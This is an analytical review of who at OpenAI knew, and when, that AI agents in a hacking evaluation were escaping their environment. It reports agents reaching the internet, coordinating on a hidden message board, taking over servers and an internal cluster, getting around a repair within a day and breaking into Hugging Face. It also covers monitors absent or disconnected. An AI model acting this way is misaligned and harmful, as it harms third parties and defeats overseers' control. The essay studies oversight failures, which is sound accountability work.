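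Within two days, staff had preserved the old server's storage, removed a shared password from new runs, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the company that makes the software. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so anyone who checked would have had some reason to think the repair had worked. The agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. Because staff had made a real attempt to fix the problem, the earlier takeover counts for less as a warning.

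But the repair addressed only the server, not the agents' behaviour. When the tests restarted on 7 July, the agents faced the same tasks, many of them perhaps impossible. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Knight Capital's regulator similarly criticised that firm for fixing only the exact problem at hand.

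A reviewer who faults the restart still has to name a concrete step the leaders should have taken, as the *Bemba* majority required. The leaders could have kept ExploitGym switched off until someone had read what the agents had written on the old server, which staff had saved. Or they could have restarted it with a monitor reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the system as of late August, after the company had revised it, so the July version might have done worse.

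The leaders' defence is that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to them at the time. That may well be true, but it is a weaker answer to whether they had reason to know, because the June responders had already identified the board and its contents were in the storage that staff saved on 5 July. A leader who asked whether anything like this had happened before should have heard about the board. Even without knowing about it, the leaders had reason enough to ask what would stop the agents next time, because a server with internet access had been taken over, apparently by agents in a hacking test.

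### After the break-in

On the published record, Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI's leaders little reason to suspect their own agents. They contacted Hugging Face the next day to protect OpenAI's data, as a customer would. Someone who knew everything the three groups had seen might have asked whether OpenAI's agents were involved.

The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI later adopted a 30-minute rule, which would have required a pause by about 12:33. A reviewer should not apply that rule retrospectively, but the delay is a fair reason for adopting one.

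OpenAI did much better on 20 July, when it connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face the same day. It took longer to shut down the models involved: it reported that it had shut down most of that family of models by 23 July, but found another copy still running on 29 July.

### Results by role and date

The table applies two standards, "had reason to know" and the stricter "should have known", which adds a duty to seek information. It applies them by analogy and only to what OpenAI has disclosed.

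| Date and role | Had reason to know? | Should have known? | Was the response reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May, observing team | Yes, from what it saw | Yes | Unknown |
| Late May, on-call responders | No, unless the team told them | No | They had nothing to respond to |
| Late May, leaders | No, unless someone told them | Perhaps, if staff had no clear way to report such behaviour | They had nothing to respond to |
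| 27 June, observing team | Yes, since May | Yes | Unknown |
| 27 June, on-call responders | Yes | Yes | In part. They found the cause but missed the takeover and left the run going |
| 27 June, leaders | Unclear. It depends on who received the advice | Probably, because agents had crossed a boundary and somebody had to decide what to do | Unknown |
| 5 to 7 July, observing team | Yes, since May | Yes | Unknown |
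| 5 to 7 July, on-call responders | Yes | Yes | Mostly. They found the takeover and contained it |
| 5 to 7 July, leaders | Yes | Yes | The repair was reasonable. The restart was not, unless they had taken precautions that OpenAI has not described |
| 19 and 20 July, responders and leaders | Yes, but too late to prevent the break-in | Yes, but too late | Slow on the first day, good on the second |

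The two tests give different results only for the leaders before 5 July. A duty to seek information makes a difference there, since the people below them already had the facts.

None of this justifies treating anyone as having known that agents would break into Hugging Face. The June responders come closest to meeting the ICC's test for civilians, but they investigated the warning and misjudged it rather than disregarding it. A finding of negligence would fit them better, though a modest one on present evidence. The case against whoever approved the restart is stronger.

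### Scattered knowledge

The May team knew that agents had reached the internet. The June responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network. By 5 July the leaders knew that someone had taken over the server. Together these facts were very alarming, but if no group knew what the others knew, combining them to conclude that "OpenAI knew" would repeat the mistake that the D.C. Circuit corrected in the SAIC case.

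OpenAI's defenders can say that the signals did not look like parts of one problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". Its technical report adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A research team that sees an agent leave a note may suspect cheating, which is common in training, while a security engineer who sees a port sweep suspects intruders, so they would file their reports in different places.

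Bringing such reports together was part of somebody's job. The leaders who did not know about the message board were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. If a finding their own on-call staff had made eight days earlier did not reach them, the reporting system had failed, and they were better placed than anyone to notice its weakness. Not having been told is a good defence for an engineer, but a weaker one for whoever decides what engineers must pass on.

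OpenAI has more or less accepted the criticism of the company, though not of any individual. In its blog post, it acknowledged that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident. Its plans include defined triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI has since had to clarify who can stop or restart a run, so some staff in July were probably unsure whether the decision was theirs.

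OpenAI's two accounts use different wording on whether anyone was at fault. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post published the same day says the signals "should have" done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the milder wording, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quoted the stronger wording and attributed it to the technical report.

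To a reviewer, "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" implies that somebody fell short. But both sentences begin by invoking hindsight, and if staff needed hindsight to see what the signals meant, they were not at fault for missing it. Neither sentence is therefore a safe basis for a finding against an individual. The admission about escalation is more useful because OpenAI made it without that qualification.

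### Who is investigating

On 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. On 16 November, California sued over OpenAI's monitoring.

The Senate subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and also requested documents about its internal policies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Deccan Chronicle reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. His criticism could refer to the June advice or the July restart. It applies better to the restart, because staff knew about the takeover by then.

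Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asserting that the company was "on notice of the risks" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Because they wrote three weeks before OpenAI published its dates, their case for notice rested on weaker evidence than is now available. But they told OpenAI to preserve the right records: anything about when it became aware of the intrusion, which staff knew about it, and whether anyone had complained about safeguards or recommended more human monitoring.

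The European Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies, and that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers internal tests like these. If it does, OpenAI may avoid a fine under the Act however much its staff knew.

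A private lawsuit raises the question of knowledge most directly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group sued on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on a California computer crime law covering anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a system or causes someone else to. The group also cites a newer state law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

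Under the newer law, OpenAI can't defend itself by blaming the agents, but that does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The published record supports a version of that claim for OpenAI's own network, but it doesn't show that anyone knew of the access to Hugging Face before 20 July. Much may therefore depend on what the court thinks a defendant has to know.

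### The argument over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues object to officials and companies describing the agents in the incident as "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that these words suggest the software had intentions of its own, when its outputs result from people's decisions. They also argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They would start from management's decisions and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards.

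The dated record gives them a good deal of support. People advised that the June run could continue, people restarted the tests in July, and people had left these evaluations without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere. The METR and Redwood review also fits their complaint, since it assessed the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's investigation of itself.

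But they overstate the point. They see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, although the agents got around a serious repair within about a day. They also count 64 days of failure, from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model. Responders, however, began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, after 54 days, and only the first 46 days could have affected whether the break-in happened.

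Strong language doesn't seem to have distracted the investigators much from what OpenAI's staff knew and decided. Hawley complains of rogue behaviour but also attacks the decision to keep testing. Senator Richard Blumenthal writes of agents "going rogue" but also asks when OpenAI's staff found out.

Ignoring the model's behaviour could even help management, because an investigator would miss evidence of what people knew. OpenAI found in reviews after the incident that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often during one training run. If someone saw that pattern in June, that is evidence that they had notice before the restart. It is better to ask first what the agents did, then who could see it, and then what those people decided.

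### Facts that would change the verdict

The most important missing document is what the June responders wrote when they closed or passed on their alert. It might show that they knew about the internet access in May. In that case, this was their second warning about an uncorrected problem, and the finding against them should be harsher. Or it might show that they asked to stop the run and a manager refused. The number of similar alerts they had handled that month also matters, because their advice looks more understandable if ExploitGym set off the port-sweep alarm every weekend.

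An inquiry also needs to establish who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had read. A leader who had only a summary describing a software fault that engineers had fixed would have been less careless than one who had the full list of what responders found. OpenAI was still reviewing the practices behind its early response when it published its reports.

Events outside the ExploitGym runs could matter even more. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) describes nearly 20,000 posts left on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers who found the posts suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off access. If so, somebody at the company knew before the July restart that its agents were using an outsider's property without permission, which is much closer to the eventual harm than a port sweep. If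 the news had also reached the company's leaders, "not apparent" would be very hard to accept.

Blumenthal also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked for a list of these incidents and for the date the board-level Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches. Earlier escapes would strengthen the case against the leaders most, because they would make it harder to describe the July events as new.

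Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, writes that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood data on only one week. The period from late May to the restart was longer than that, so most of what staff saw and decided would fall outside that review. Representative Casar's office called OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter "insufficient" because it did not include the logs.

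Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who are potential witnesses. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. They allege that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is true, an investigator should interview them and ask in particular whether anyone argued against restarting the tests.
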